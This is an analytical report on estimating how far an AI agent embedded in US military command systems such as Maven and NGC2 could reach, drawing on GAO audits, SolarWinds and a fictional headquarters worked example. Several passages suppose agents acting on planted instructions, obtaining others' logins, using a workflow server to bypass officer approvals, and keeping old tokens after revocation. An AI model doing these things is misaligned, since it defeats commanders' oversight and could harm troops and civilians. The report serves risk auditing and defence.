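Tom's Hardware reports that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that rate, a fault that went unnoticed for 90 minutes could expose 1,500 recommendations to error, even if someone revoked access as soon as the fault was noticed. Each recommendation would still be subject to human review. Many might also be correct, since a fault that affects one type of truck spoils only the recommendations involving that type.

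The article attributes the figure to a speech by Whitworth at a Palantir conference in March 2026, citing The Register, a technology news site. But the number is older, and began as the name of an exercise and a rate people hoped to reach. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* (2023) mentions an exercise called "1,000 Decisions an hour" in June 2023, which tested whether the corps' data were ready for use. In AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey* (2024), Cogbill, who gave Maven a grade of "C", uses the same name for checks held every 90 days, in which people compare the software's labels with what analysts see.

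In August 2024 Probasco wrote that Army leaders "hope" to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports that Whitworth used nearly the same words at a conference in May 2025 and called the idea a "new vision". He may have announced a real capability ten months later, or somebody may have restated the Army's hope as fact as the number passed from one report to the next.

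Neither version is a published measurement, and neither includes an error rate. The older one counts dismissed targets as decisions, so 1,000 decisions might yield far fewer recommendations to strike. The newer one does not specify whether the rate is for one headquarters or all users combined, or whether Maven could sustain that rate for 90 minutes.

The numbers for strikes are firmer. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to CSIS. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days.

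| Rate | Per hour | In 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations, as claimed | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Targets struck, first day | about 42 | about 63 |
| Targets struck, whole campaign | about 14 | about 21 |

These rates measure different things. Maven may have produced many recommendations for each strike, and people may have found some of the targets without it. For harm that needs a person's approval, the strike rates are probably the better guide to what has happened so far. The claimed rate is closer to an upper limit on what reviewers might face.

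A small staff could not properly check 1,000 recommendations an hour. Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. If all 20 did nothing but review, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If a proper check took five minutes, in 90 minutes they could check 360 of the 1,500 recommendations. The other 1,140 would wait, or somebody would approve them without a proper check.

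## How far US command systems are connected today

Every search and count described so far depends on knowing which connections work. By October 2026 US headquarters shared much more data than two years earlier, mainly through Maven, but the Army's newest command network had reached only two divisions. There is far less public evidence that software in one command system can give orders through another.

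### A ladder for judging connections

Officials may call two systems "connected" when the link is only a line on a slide, or when thousands of people use it every day. An auditor can sort such claims with a ladder of five rungs:

| Rung | What the evidence must show | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | A document or official names the systems to be joined | A slogan that names no systems |
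| Demonstrated | Data or an instruction passed between the systems in a test or exercise | A vendor's description of what its product can do |
| Fielded | A unit has the link and can use it outside a test | A contract award |
| In routine use | Staff depend on the link in their ordinary work | A count of people with accounts |
| Working under jamming or network loss | Messages still get through while someone disrupts the network | A test on a network that nobody disrupted |

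A rating applies to one link, in one direction, between named systems in a named unit, so "NGC2 is fielded" is too broad to rate. Links don't always reach the rungs in order, because the Army tests some prototypes under jamming before it issues them widely. The auditor should record performance under jamming separately, alongside the highest of the other four rungs that the link has reached.

To estimate an AI's present reach, the auditor counts links that are fielded or in routine use. A fielded link counts even if staff don't use it, because the AI's account may be able to. A link demonstrated in an exercise counts only if engineers left it in place afterward, and a planned link belongs in a forecast.

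The auditor also needs to record what kind of connection each claim describes. A user account lets a person or program log in, a data feed carries information from one system into another, and a tasking link carries orders.

One kind of connection can grow without another. If a headquarters gives logins to 500 more officers, the map on their screens may draw on the same sources as before. If engineers then add a feed of truck locations, all 500 can see the trucks, but none can use the map to redirect one unless the dispatch system accepts orders from it.

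### GAO's audit of April 2025

The most thorough public account of these connections is GAO's April 2025 audit. Over more than two years, its auditors read strategies, plans and briefings, some classified, and interviewed officials from the services and all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world. The audit is good evidence of how the Pentagon was managing the effort to connect its systems, but weaker evidence of how many links worked, because the auditors did not test them.

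The Pentagon first promoted CJADC2 as a way to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely view this idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. An AI in the middle of such a network might have had a path from every sensor to every weapon, so the retreat from this idea matters for blast radius. The Pentagon now aims to connect selected forces, but GAO's audit doesn't list which ones.

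Each organisation was building its own system. Indo-Pacific Command had the Joint Fires Network, European Command had an environment for sharing data with allies, and Transportation Command had a logistics dashboard. The Air Force, Army and Navy each had a separate program. Officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2.

Some of the barriers between these systems were technical. An application programming interface (API) is an access point through which one program can request data or actions from another. Many contractors' APIs are proprietary, which can restrict the government's ability to connect or update applications. Full command of a contested battlefield would also require linking hundreds of critical systems.

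Classification is a barrier that better software would not remove. Data at each level may have to stay on certain networks, and a label such as NOFORN, which forbids release to any foreigner, is hard to change once applied. Officials told GAO about a secret database with this label that was critical to cooperation with Australia and the United Kingdom. The services' authority to classify data does not let them arrange transfers between classification levels, which officials blamed for some of the longest delays in sharing.

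The 18 organisations in the US intelligence community follow their own data standards and often do not provide data to the wider Pentagon. Agreements with allies can also keep data separate. For example, if Australia and Japan each agree to share data with the United States but not with each other, the United States cannot put both countries in the same data environment, according to combatant command officials.

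In 2023 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office began working on a data integration layer to join these sources. After a change of leadership, its officials described the layer as a computing environment that connects data held in many separate systems. They told GAO that the department would have no single department-wide repository or integration layer. If that is still the plan, no single list of accounts will show everything an AI can reach.

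### What GAO found working

By April 2025 the Pentagon had held 12 Global Information Dominance Experiments. The same office was leading the series, holding an event about every three months with live data on operational networks. US Central Command said that methods from one experiment let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. Some combatant commands had also adopted the link that shows planners where a course of action would run short of supplies.

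The XVIII Airborne Corps, which runs its own experiments, reported 62 software updates in 10 months and a 600 percent improvement in "software efficiency". GAO does not explain how the corps measured efficiency, so the number of updates is more informative. GAO notes in a footnote that other positive examples are classified, so the public version of the audit probably understates how much was working.

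The experiments were also the basis for Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks's announcement in February 2024 that a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2 was "real and ready now". *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (Demarest, 2024) quotes her as adding that, for security reasons, she couldn't say where it was or what it was for.

Her claim and GAO's findings could both be correct if a few systems worked well together in one place. But nobody can rate a link without knowing which systems it joins, so an auditor could write only that an official reported something as fielded.

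GAO recommended that the Pentagon create a framework to guide spending and measure progress, share the lessons of its experiments, and deal with the main barriers. The Pentagon accepted two and partly accepted the one about a framework, saying an existing management process would supply the information as that process matured. GAO's website lists all three as open, but GAO updates an entry after confirming what the Pentagon has done, so some work may be under way.

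### Maven's spread

The Pentagon has since committed more heavily to a single platform, Maven, than its officials' comments to GAO suggested. In a memo of 9 March 2026, which DefenseScoop (2026) obtained, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that Maven become a program of record, an official program with stable funding. He wrote that this would support "enterprise-wide integration". According to Bloomberg (2026), the memo puts the Army in charge of all Maven contracts, and access is expected to expand rapidly at regional headquarters and on military networks.

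The Pentagon planned to complete the change by the end of September but does not appear to have publicly confirmed that it did. Even if it did, engineers still have to build each connection, because the decision provides only money and management.

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every combatant command used Maven. The war with Iran provides the best evidence that this use is routine. Terrill, in Military Times, cites officials who say the military used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day.

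The pages of text are evidence that data feeds are in daily use. The strikes are evidence that people acted on what they saw in Maven, but the published figures don't cover how the resulting orders reached the crews. Staff might have sent the orders through Maven, typed them into another system or read them over a radio.

The Marine Corps' new Maven license, which took effect on 1 October, mainly makes accounts more widely available. Under the previous license, only certain Marine commands could use Maven, and only on the military's secret-level network. Now every command, including the reserves, can request accounts on any network its people are cleared to use. About 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August training summit, and that number will presumably rise.

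A Marine with accounts on two networks can log in to Maven on both, but the license doesn't move any data between them. The Marines' switch from filing situation reports manually to filing them in a Maven application is better evidence of a new data connection, because the information in those reports now goes straight into the platform.

In September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data. The trade news site ExecutiveGov also reported him saying that it was expanding into logistics, readiness and budgeting. Stanley apparently did not name the systems, so outsiders can't check the number. Merging systems removes the barriers between them, so an AI with broad rights in Maven might read munitions and budget figures that once required separate accounts. Most of this growth is in data feeds. Stanley said the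 department was still working toward a "golden thread" running from sensors to decisions.

### Operation Jailbreak

In May 2026, according to Military Times, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators he admired how Ukraine had joined its drones, sensors and weapons in a single network, called Delta, and contrasted it with American systems that struggle to share data. His testimony is consistent with the reports of Maven's spread, because Maven combines data for headquarters staff, while Driscoll was concerned largely with equipment in the field, such as drones and radars.

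Driscoll blamed a budget process that for decades had rewarded companies for protecting their intellectual property. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, also blamed the Army's own requirements, which had held vendors to standards several decades old and had never asked them for a modern API. In Federal News Network's *Army asks its vendors to ‘jailbreak’ their own systems*, he describes a 737-page document that specifies the format of some messages bit by bit.

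Operation Jailbreak was an attempt to fix this quickly. About 600 people from 50 companies gathered at Fort Carson, Colorado, where they built new interfaces and documented existing ones that the Army had not been using. They could also work with an Army cyber team to keep the new interfaces secure. The Army put the documentation in a shared marketplace for APIs, so one company's engineers could look up how to connect to another's product. The first round was due to end on 6 June, and leaders wanted the interfaces used in real operations within 30 days.

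Driscoll was describing a plan when he told the senators that thousands of pieces of equipment would be able to send and receive information. Miller went further, saying that the Army had "already been pushing updates" from Fort Carson to Central Command. He also said that one of the first systems the engineers opened was the Army's command platform, which they could now connect to radars, cameras and effectors (weapons and other devices that act on a target) to stop drones.

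If the connection lets the command platform give instructions to the effectors, it is a tasking link and could be very important for an AI in that platform. Miller's remarks don't make clear whether the connection allows this or whether Central Command has such a connection.

A documented interface removes much of the work of connecting an AI agent, though it doesn't give anyone permission to use the interface. Making that connection easier is one of the Army's reasons for the operation. Driscoll told reporters that the Army could now put "software and agentic solutions and AI into the loop" with soldiers who currently watch eight or nine screens.

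### The NGC2 data layer

The Army wants to avoid the problem in new equipment by requiring a connection to NGC2 from the start. David Meyer, who directs the office that identifies gaps in the Army's capabilities, says in DVIDS's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* that his first question about a new sensor is, "does it talk to NGC2?" His office didn't ask that question a year and a half earlier.

Until recently, though, NGC2 was itself split into separate versions. Anduril led one for the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado, and Lockheed Martin led another for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. Breaking Defense reports that the two divisions also had different networks. On 22 June 2026, the U.S. Army announced a common data layer for both. Anduril leads the work, which combines its Lattice software with Palantir's Foundry and Raft's registries.

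In DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*, an Anduril manager says the company had begun installing the data layer in the 25th Infantry Division and hoped to finish by the end of the year. Palantir's software is in both Maven and NGC2, which may make the two easier to join, but that doesn't show that an account in one can read or change anything in the other.

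The Army has demonstrated several connections within NGC2 during exercises. In March 2026 it passed data from an aviation system to a fires unit. In May the 25th Infantry Division combined sensors, fires systems and airspace management on one data platform, working from Hawaii, the Philippines and the continental United States at the same time.

The clearest tasking link appears in a photo caption in *Army Launches Data Operations Center, Giving Warfighters Decisive Edge*, from the Department of War (the name the Pentagon now uses). In February, forward observers in Hawaii used the NGC2 prototype to send a digital fire mission that might previously have been a voice call over the radio. A soldier sent the instruction, so the exercise doesn't show that an AI's account could have done the same.

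The Army opened its Data Operations Center in April because much of its information was spread across old systems and separate organisations. *Army Launches Data Operations Center Pilot Program* (Jamison, 2026) describes an exercise in which delays in the Army's intelligence data platform disrupted the 4th Infantry Division's targeting. There was no help desk, so officers had to troubleshoot such problems themselves.

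In July about 10,000 soldiers from the division tested NGC2 in the Mojave Desert. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) is the most useful account because its reporter watched for four days and spoke to dozens of soldiers. The soldiers found the live location tracking and some of the AI applications useful. They also said that connections failed fairly often, that some applications didn't show all the data they needed, and that hardware overheated. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

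Borgeson (2026), in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, explains that computer models simulated neighbouring divisions and parts of III Armored Corps, and generated message traffic to load the network. This is a sensible way to test whether NGC2 can handle the volume, but it provides no evidence that the real neighbouring divisions have working connections to it.

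The U.S. Army plans for the headquarters of I Corps in Washington state and some of the corps's units to receive NGC2 next, starting later in 2026. Joe Welch, who manages the Army's command and control programs, told DefenseScoop that the data and application layers are easier to provide at higher headquarters than radios and small computers are at lower levels. An AI in a corps headquarters may therefore gain access to a large amount of data well before the companies and platoons below it have reliable digital links.

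The rest of the Army will take much longer. The Pentagon's schedule for NGC2 runs through fiscal year 2032, according to ExecutiveGov. In its audit of the Army's networks, GAO recommended a detailed fielding schedule and an estimate of the total cost, and the Pentagon agreed to both.

### Connections under jamming

At Ivy Mass, the 4th Infantry Division's exercise in spring 2026, the Army attacked NGC2 with jamming, cyber, space and GPS threats together for the first time. The organisers used a dozen high-powered jammers, so soldiers had to deal with real interference. But domestic rules prevented real GPS jamming, so the organisers used other devices to reproduce its effects.

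Weak jamming often worked better than strong jamming. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces* describes a unit whose communications became slow and unreliable. The soldiers assumed the equipment was faulty and tried to repair it, so they never switched on the gear that would have detected the jamming. The commander of the opposing force, Lieutenant Colonel John Brasher, said degrading the network was "more helpful than just shutting it down", because a unit that knows it has lost its network will look for another way to communicate.

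Command posts that stayed well away from the enemy could still communicate with units further back. The Army is developing software to help users distinguish jamming from an ordinary fault. But it has not published the share of messages that got through, and its simulation team hopes to model such attacks more fully in the next experiment. The fairest rating is that some of NGC2's links worked some of the time under jamming in an exercise.

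An AI's reach through a partly jammed network is hard to state as one number, because an order might get through while the message cancelling it does not. The auditor should therefore record the AI's reach separately for working, degraded and cut-off links, and not assume that a degraded link gives it half the reach of a working one.

### What the speakers stand to gain

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people and companies with a stake in how connected the systems appear. Hicks announced the "minimum viable capability" in a year when the Pentagon's budget plan included $1.4 billion for CJADC2, and her department had run the experiments behind the capability. Stanley's office promotes Maven, so it benefits if Maven seems to be replacing older systems. Anduril has an Army contract worth up to $20 billion over ten years, and Lockheed Martin has said it will look for other opportunities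 in NGC2.

Driscoll had reasons to give a low estimate of how connected the Army's systems are now and a high estimate of how connected they soon will be. The more fragmented the Army's systems appeared, the more necessary Operation Jailbreak seemed, and the promise to connect thousands of pieces of equipment made it look worth supporting. His description of Delta also supported the case for the operation, and he may have made Ukraine's network sound more complete than it is.

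The Army as a whole needs to show both progress and unfinished work, because nearly $4 billion for further NGC2 development depends on next year's budget. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, gave a verdict that suits that need well: "Ready, but not done". But his admission that some equipment couldn't cope with the heat is more credible than his praise, because it reflects badly on a system his own division helped develop.

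GAO doesn't sell or operate any of these systems, but its job is to find shortcomings. Some officials who complained to it about poor guidance may also have been explaining their own slow progress. Secrecy makes all these judgments harder, and a military may exaggerate its connections to deter an enemy or play them down to hide them.

### The evidence on the ladder

| Connection | Kind | Rung supported by public evidence | Main uncertainty |
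|---|---|---|---|
| "Minimum viable" CJADC2, 2024 | Unknown | Fielded, according to one official | Which systems it joined |
| Planning and supply data at Central Command | Feed | Fielded, probably in routine use | How often staff rely on it |
| Maven in the combatant commands | Accounts and feeds | In routine use | Which feeds each command receives |
| Maven across the Marine Corps | Accounts | Fielded, and in routine use by about 5,500 people | Whether new accounts bring new feeds |
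| Operation Jailbreak's interfaces | Feeds, possibly tasking | Demonstrated, with some fielded according to one official | Which ones Central Command received |
| NGC2 in the 4th Infantry Division | Mostly feeds | Fielded as a prototype, and partly working under jamming | How many messages get through |
| Observers to artillery in the 25th Infantry Division | Tasking | Demonstrated | Whether the link stayed in place afterwards |
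| One NGC2 data layer for both divisions | Feeds | Planned for the end of 2026, with installation under way | Whether older systems will connect to it |

Accounts and data feeds have the highest ratings. The only clear tasking link is the fire mission in Hawaii, although in 2024 the XVIII Airborne Corps could pass a target to a Marine missile system in under a minute. An outsider could therefore draw the arrows for data feeds around a Maven headquarters with some confidence, but would have to mark most tasking arrows as "unknown".

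The final estimate should not treat unknown links as absent. Links that can fire weapons are among those the military has most reason to classify, so they may well exist without appearing in a press release.

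## Whether gaps between systems limit an AI's reach

The gaps between US command systems are a good reason to think an AI in one system could do less harm than program documents suggest, because it can't send orders directly to systems that aren't linked to its own. The gaps give much less protection against false information, which people can carry from one system to another, and against faults in software that several networks share.

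### The argument from stovepipes

A stovepipe is a system built for one organisation or purpose that exchanges little data with others. To change anything in a stovepipe, an AI outside it needs a route, permission, and a message in a format the system can read. Program claims often count planned links as working ones, so an auditor who removes those links will find a smaller reach. The difference can be large because a missing link also cuts off everything beyond it. If 15 of the 20 systems on an AI's graph lie behind one planned gateway, the AI can reach only five today.

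Some of these gaps limit an AI more than others. If there is no route to a system, an AI can't reach it even with a stolen password. Separate accounts stop an AI that keeps to its own permissions, but may not stop one that finds somebody else's password. A difference in format is the weakest barrier, since it often lasts only until somebody writes translation software, which AI agents can do.

Gaps between systems work best against failures that start in one place and have to spread through software. For example, an agent in a supply system might mistakenly cancel deliveries, but it won't look for a way into the artillery network. Gaps offer almost no protection against a fault in a model that already runs on both sides.

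The 2020 SolarWinds compromise is good evidence that a gap can stop an attack. Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a program many organisations used to manage their networks. The code lay dormant for about two weeks, then contacted servers the intruders controlled. CISA (2021), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, reported in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden that some victims' firewalls had blocked these connections and that the intruders got no further on those networks.

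CISA cautioned that blocking outgoing connections doesn't work against every kind of intrusion and may be impractical for some agencies. It could well fail against an AI agent. The SolarWinds intruders had to direct their code from outside, but a model running inside a network can choose its next step without outside direction.

### People who copy across the gap

A hand relay is a person who copies output from one system into another that is not connected to it. The "swivel chair" work in US operations centers is largely this kind of copying. GAO attributes it partly to differences in classification and format, so the barriers that stop software from moving data between systems are also part of why people move it by hand.

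Suppose an AI on an intelligence network writes a summary that puts an enemy battery in the wrong village. An analyst types the grid reference into a separate fires system, where it appears under the analyst's name. The AI has no account on the fires system, but its error is now in that system, and a gunner who checks the entry may not know that the grid reference came from an AI.

The access graph therefore needs an arrow that runs through the analyst. The AI can send information along this arrow but can't control the system on the other side, so in the grades used earlier, its reach there drops from changing records to recommending. Planted instructions could also cross this way. Retyping a grid reference won't carry any across, but transferring a whole report on a disk might deliver hidden text to another AI on the other side.

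The person copying entries between systems may notice a mistake, but noticing it doesn't always stop it. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays a CNN report about the first day of the war with Iran. According to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some target records were out of date, and senior commanders approved some of those strikes anyway because they were in a hurry. An analyst copying entries may have neither the warnings those commanders had nor their authority to stop.

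A hand relay is more dependable as a limit on speed. If two clerks can each copy one entry a minute, only 120 entries an hour will cross the gap, even if the AI produces 1,000. The auditor can use the clerks' rate as *r* in the formula for effects before a stop. That limit may not last, because the Pentagon is trying to eliminate such work. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, from the U.S. Army, describes Maven as designed to automate tasks soldiers used to do in older systems, such as the Command Post Computing Environment.

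### Shared updates and logins

Two networks with no link between them may still install updates from the same company. GAO's *Cybersecurity* describes how the SolarWinds intruders exploited such updates. They were inside the company's network by January 2019 and first inserted harmless test code into its products. In February 2020 they began adding malicious code to a file that SolarWinds included in its updates, which customers could download from late March to early June. The intruders compromised nine federal agencies without needing a connection between any two of them.

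SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a malicious update, but that the intruders compromised fewer than 100. Selective targeting explains this difference better than separation between systems does, since GAO describes the compromised customers as having high intelligence value. The larger number is therefore closer to the intruders' reach.

In an access graph, a supplier's update system has an "administer" arrow to every installation that accepts its updates. An AI component can use those arrows only if it can change the updates, as a coding agent at the supplier might. Even if no AI can change them, the auditor should run a separate search from the update system, because a faulty model version could reach several unconnected networks in the same week. A network with no outside connection is still exposed if its staff install the update from a disk.

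A shared sign-in service can undo separation more directly. The SolarWinds intruders abused identity management systems to reach email and other data, according to CISA. In Microsoft's Entra service, one credential signs in a whole group of AI agents, and the group can span separate organisations. Datadog Security Labs explains that one organisation can publish a template from which others create agents in their own directories, so a credential added to the template works in all those directories. Microsoft bars agents from some of the most powerful roles, including Global Administrator, but allows others, such as administrator of a company's email.

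Datadog's article is a useful warning against treating separate directories as separate systems, although Datadog sells security products and the article describes a commercial service, not a known weakness in a military network.

The objection about suppliers can also be overstated. Two headquarters can buy the same software but run it with different administrators, accounts and update schedules, so that a password stolen from one doesn't give access to the other. Officials from several organisations told GAO they were worried about depending on a single contractor's AI software, but the danger GAO describes is mainly the cost and difficulty of switching. Tom's Hardware reported that the Army combined 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement in 2025, but combining contracts doesn't merge the accounts on the systems they cover.

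Combining systems might close the gaps between them, as may have happened when Maven replaced older analysis systems. The auditor needs to know who can push an update to each system, who runs its sign-in service, and who can administer it, because none of this can be determined from the supplier's name alone.

### Which links come first

If engineers connect the most dangerous systems first, a count of missing links will make an AI look safer than it is. For example, a force might have 100 systems, 10 of which can direct weapons. If the systems are weighted for danger, with 9 for each of those 10 and 1 for each of the others, the total weight is 180. An AI connected to the 10 weapon systems and 10 others would reach only 20% of the systems but 56% of the total weight.

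Some evidence suggests the Pentagon is working in roughly this order. Its March 2026 memo on Maven makes AI central to its effort to link sensors with shooters, according to Bloomberg Government. Tom's Hardware describes a Maven function that proposes weapons and munitions for each target, and CSIS reports that the interface also allows "user tasking". An AI in Maven is therefore already close to decisions about strikes, even if thousands of less important systems remain unconnected.

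But an AI system that can make recommendations about a weapon does not thereby have permission to task it. Some of the new connections are also less immediately dangerous, such as the link between planning and supply data at Central Command.

An auditor with access to the network can check whether the AI has a working route to, and an accepted account on, each weapon system and each system that assigns drones or aircraft. An outsider usually can't check this, and so shouldn't assume that most weapons are disconnected just because most of the force is.

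### Faults that division hides

Gaps between systems can also keep a warning from the people who need it, as happened before the school strike on the first day of the war with Iran. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019. The tool that held the remark was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and nobody passed the information to commanders. Others reviewed the building several times in later years without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual entry.

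Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to catch old or conflicting intelligence, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The article reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned, and Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data. The staff may have assumed that a platform with so many sources included all the important ones.

These accounts rely on unnamed officials, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation. A link might not have saved the school. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, writes that analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat targets first, leaving fixed sites such as the school largely unchecked. If commanders disregarded the warnings they had, they might have disregarded another. Still, a specific remark about this building would have been much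 harder to disregard than a general notice that a record was old.

Separation between systems also slowed the response to SolarWinds. Intelligence, law enforcement and company investigators worked at different classification levels, and an official told GAO that they shared information by hand when the process should have been automatic. Of the 12 agencies that gave GAO their lessons from SolarWinds and another large attack, eight said that gaps in their network coverage and logs had prevented a quick response. The agencies had the disadvantages of both connected and separate systems, because the attack reached them by a shared route and they had no quick way to compare what they saw.

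Gaps between systems slow the detection of a fault, but they also slow its spread. Suppose a faulty agent in a connected network sends 60 bad orders an hour across six brigades, and staff notice after an hour. In a divided network, the agent can reach only its own brigade and sends 10 an hour. If staff can stop it as soon as they notice, division reduces the number of bad orders as long as they notice in less than six hours.

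This reply works for a fault that spreads, but not for one that stays where it is. The record for the school could do harm without reaching any more databases, as long as it remained uncorrected until somebody used it.

A military can often let its systems share warnings without letting them pass orders. A one-way feed from the analysts' tool to the targeting database would have delivered the remark without letting software in either system fire a weapon. The feed would also give an attacker another place to plant false information, so people would need to check what arrived. In June 2026 the Pentagon introduced an AI agent project to help find targeting errors, for instance by comparing targets with public maps. Such an agent needs permission to read the target list but not to change it.

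### Which gaps deserve a deduction

An auditor should account for a gap between two systems by removing the arrow between them from the graph and running the search again. Cutting the blast radius by a flat percentage because US systems are generally "fragmented" would be a mistake, since GAO's findings describe the Pentagon as a whole and don't show whether a particular AI can reach a particular rocket launcher.

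| Gap | Deduction | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|---|
| No network route, or a firewall that blocks it | Every system reachable only by that route | Failed connections from each computer the AI could control, and a record of any files people carry across |
| Separate accounts | The system behind them, if the agent is mistaken or manipulated. For a misaligned agent, only if it can't obtain another login | A refused login, a search for stored passwords, and the names of those who run the sign-in service |
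| Different formats | None | None |
| Hand relay | The AI's control over the second system, but not its influence on the data there | Entries copied per hour, and the share of planted errors that the copiers stop |
| Separate networks with the same update source | None for a fault that arrives in an update | A list of update sources, and of the people and software able to change each update |
| No feed for warnings | None, and the auditor should allow more time for staff to notice a fault | The time a test warning takes to reach somebody who can stop the AI |

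A written policy of separation is not enough. CISA had long advised federal agencies to divide their internal networks to make it harder for intruders to move around. When Wyden asked what percentage had done so, CISA replied that it had no data.

A connection may also fail because the receiving system was switched off during the test. The auditor should therefore have an authorised account connect from the correct network at about the same time. If that account succeeds and the AI's account fails, the gap is probably real. A commander who wants the gap counted as a limit on the AI's reach should be able to arrange this test. If nobody can, the receiving system stays in the upper estimate of that reach.

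Some gaps between systems are links that engineers have built but left switched off. The auditor can exclude such a link from the blast radius only if the AI cannot switch it on through its own permissions or through any system it can administer.

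## A worked estimate for a fictional headquarters

Suppose a division headquarters has an AI agent that helps the staff plan supply runs and drone flights. Every number that describes the headquarters is invented. An auditor wants to know what the agent could do on a particular day, with all network links up, if somebody had planted instructions in the reports it reads.

### From 60 systems to 11

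Program documents list 60 systems that the agent's platform is supposed to connect. Five of them are tasking systems, which pass instructions to units, sensors or weapons. When the auditor tests the connections, only 36 of the 60 work. Of those 36, 24 are on the agent's network and 12 are on another network that the agent can't reach.

The agent can read 18 of the 24 systems on its network. It can write to 7 of those 18, including one tasking system for drones and one for supply convoys.

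Another of the seven is a server that runs workflows automatically, using its own permissions. Jarmak counts services that will act on an agent's behalf among the agent's capabilities, so this server counts. The agent can send it a workflow that writes to four systems the agent could otherwise only read, including a tasking system for radars. That brings the total to 11 writable systems, three of them tasking systems.

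| Tasking system (invented) | How the agent reaches it | Approval enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | Directly | None |
| Convoys | Directly | Convoy commander |
| Radars | Through the workflow server | Radar officer |
| Artillery | Only through clerks who retype entries | Fires officer |
| Air defence | Not at all | Not applicable |

The server can submit radar orders but can't change the radar system's settings. If it could, the agent might use the server to turn off the requirement for the radar officer's approval, and the auditor would have to enter "none" in that row.

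The agent can therefore write to 11 of the 60 advertised systems, or 18%. Some methods that Shi and colleagues describe count every resource an account can access, which would give 18 systems, or 30%. The agent can read the additional seven systems but not write to them, so it could leak their contents but couldn't change their records or send orders through them.

The count of 11 also doesn't mean the agent has ever misused the server, or that anyone has tried to make it do so. Parisel makes the same point about his own measurements, which identify combinations of permissions that somebody should review but don't show that an attack took place.

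### Weighting the tasking systems

The figure of 18% treats the drone system and a weather database as equally important. To allow for the difference, the auditor gives each tasking system a weight of 10 and every other system a weight of 1:

- All 60 systems: (5 × 10) + (55 × 1) = 105
- The 11 writable systems: (3 × 10) + (8 × 1) = 38

The weighted reach is 38 of 105, or 36%, twice the unweighted figure. If tasking systems have a weight of 3 instead, the weighted reach falls to 17 of 70, or 24%.

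*Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's guide for corporate security chiefs, multiplies scope by severity as a shortcut, and this calculation is a more detailed version of that. The result depends only on the ratio between the weights, so on Muruaga's scale, which scores resources from 0 to 1, values of 1 for a tasking system and 0.1 for any other would also give 36%.

The result can't go above 60%, however high the weight, because the agent reaches only three of the five tasking systems. A commander who thinks only tasking matters should simply ask for that fraction.

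### Fifteen orders and 12 drones

The drone system doesn't require approval for orders and accepts up to 20 an hour. The auditor estimates that staff would take 30 minutes to notice bad orders and an administrator another 15 minutes to revoke the agent's access. In those 45 minutes, the agent could send up to 15 orders, enough to redirect all 12 of the headquarters' drones, and some of them more than once.

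If each of the first 12 orders went to a different drone, the agent would have redirected the whole fleet after 36 minutes. Cutting the response time from 45 minutes to 40 would save none of the drones. Responding in 30 minutes would save two, and responding in 15 would save seven.

The limit of 20 orders an hour does more to contain the harm than the 45 minutes does, as an accident on the US stock market shows. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, a brokerage, sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, a rate of more than 5 million an hour, while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC (2013), the US markets regulator.

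The accident began in a software function that nobody meant to use. Knight had broken it in 2005 by moving some code but left it in place, and a faulty installation of new code in July 2012 let customer orders trigger it. An auditor who leaves a right off the list because the agent never uses it could miss a similar danger.

Before the market opened that day, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that identified an error and mentioned the software. Nobody acted on them, and Knight had not designed them as alerts. The auditor should therefore measure the time until somebody acts rather than until the first warning appears.

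The SEC also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving its software with the orders coming in. A similar check at this headquarters would compare the agent's drone orders with the flights staff had requested, and could shorten the 30 minutes considerably. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The 15-minute estimate for revoking access could also be too low. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. It says a token (a temporary digital pass) may remain valid after somebody stops the task that obtained it, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. Suppose the administrator disables the agent's account but leaves the agent running, and the drone system accepts its old token for another hour. The agent would then have 105 minutes, enough for 35 orders. It still couldn't redirect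 more than 12 drones, but it could send a drone away again after its crew had recalled it.

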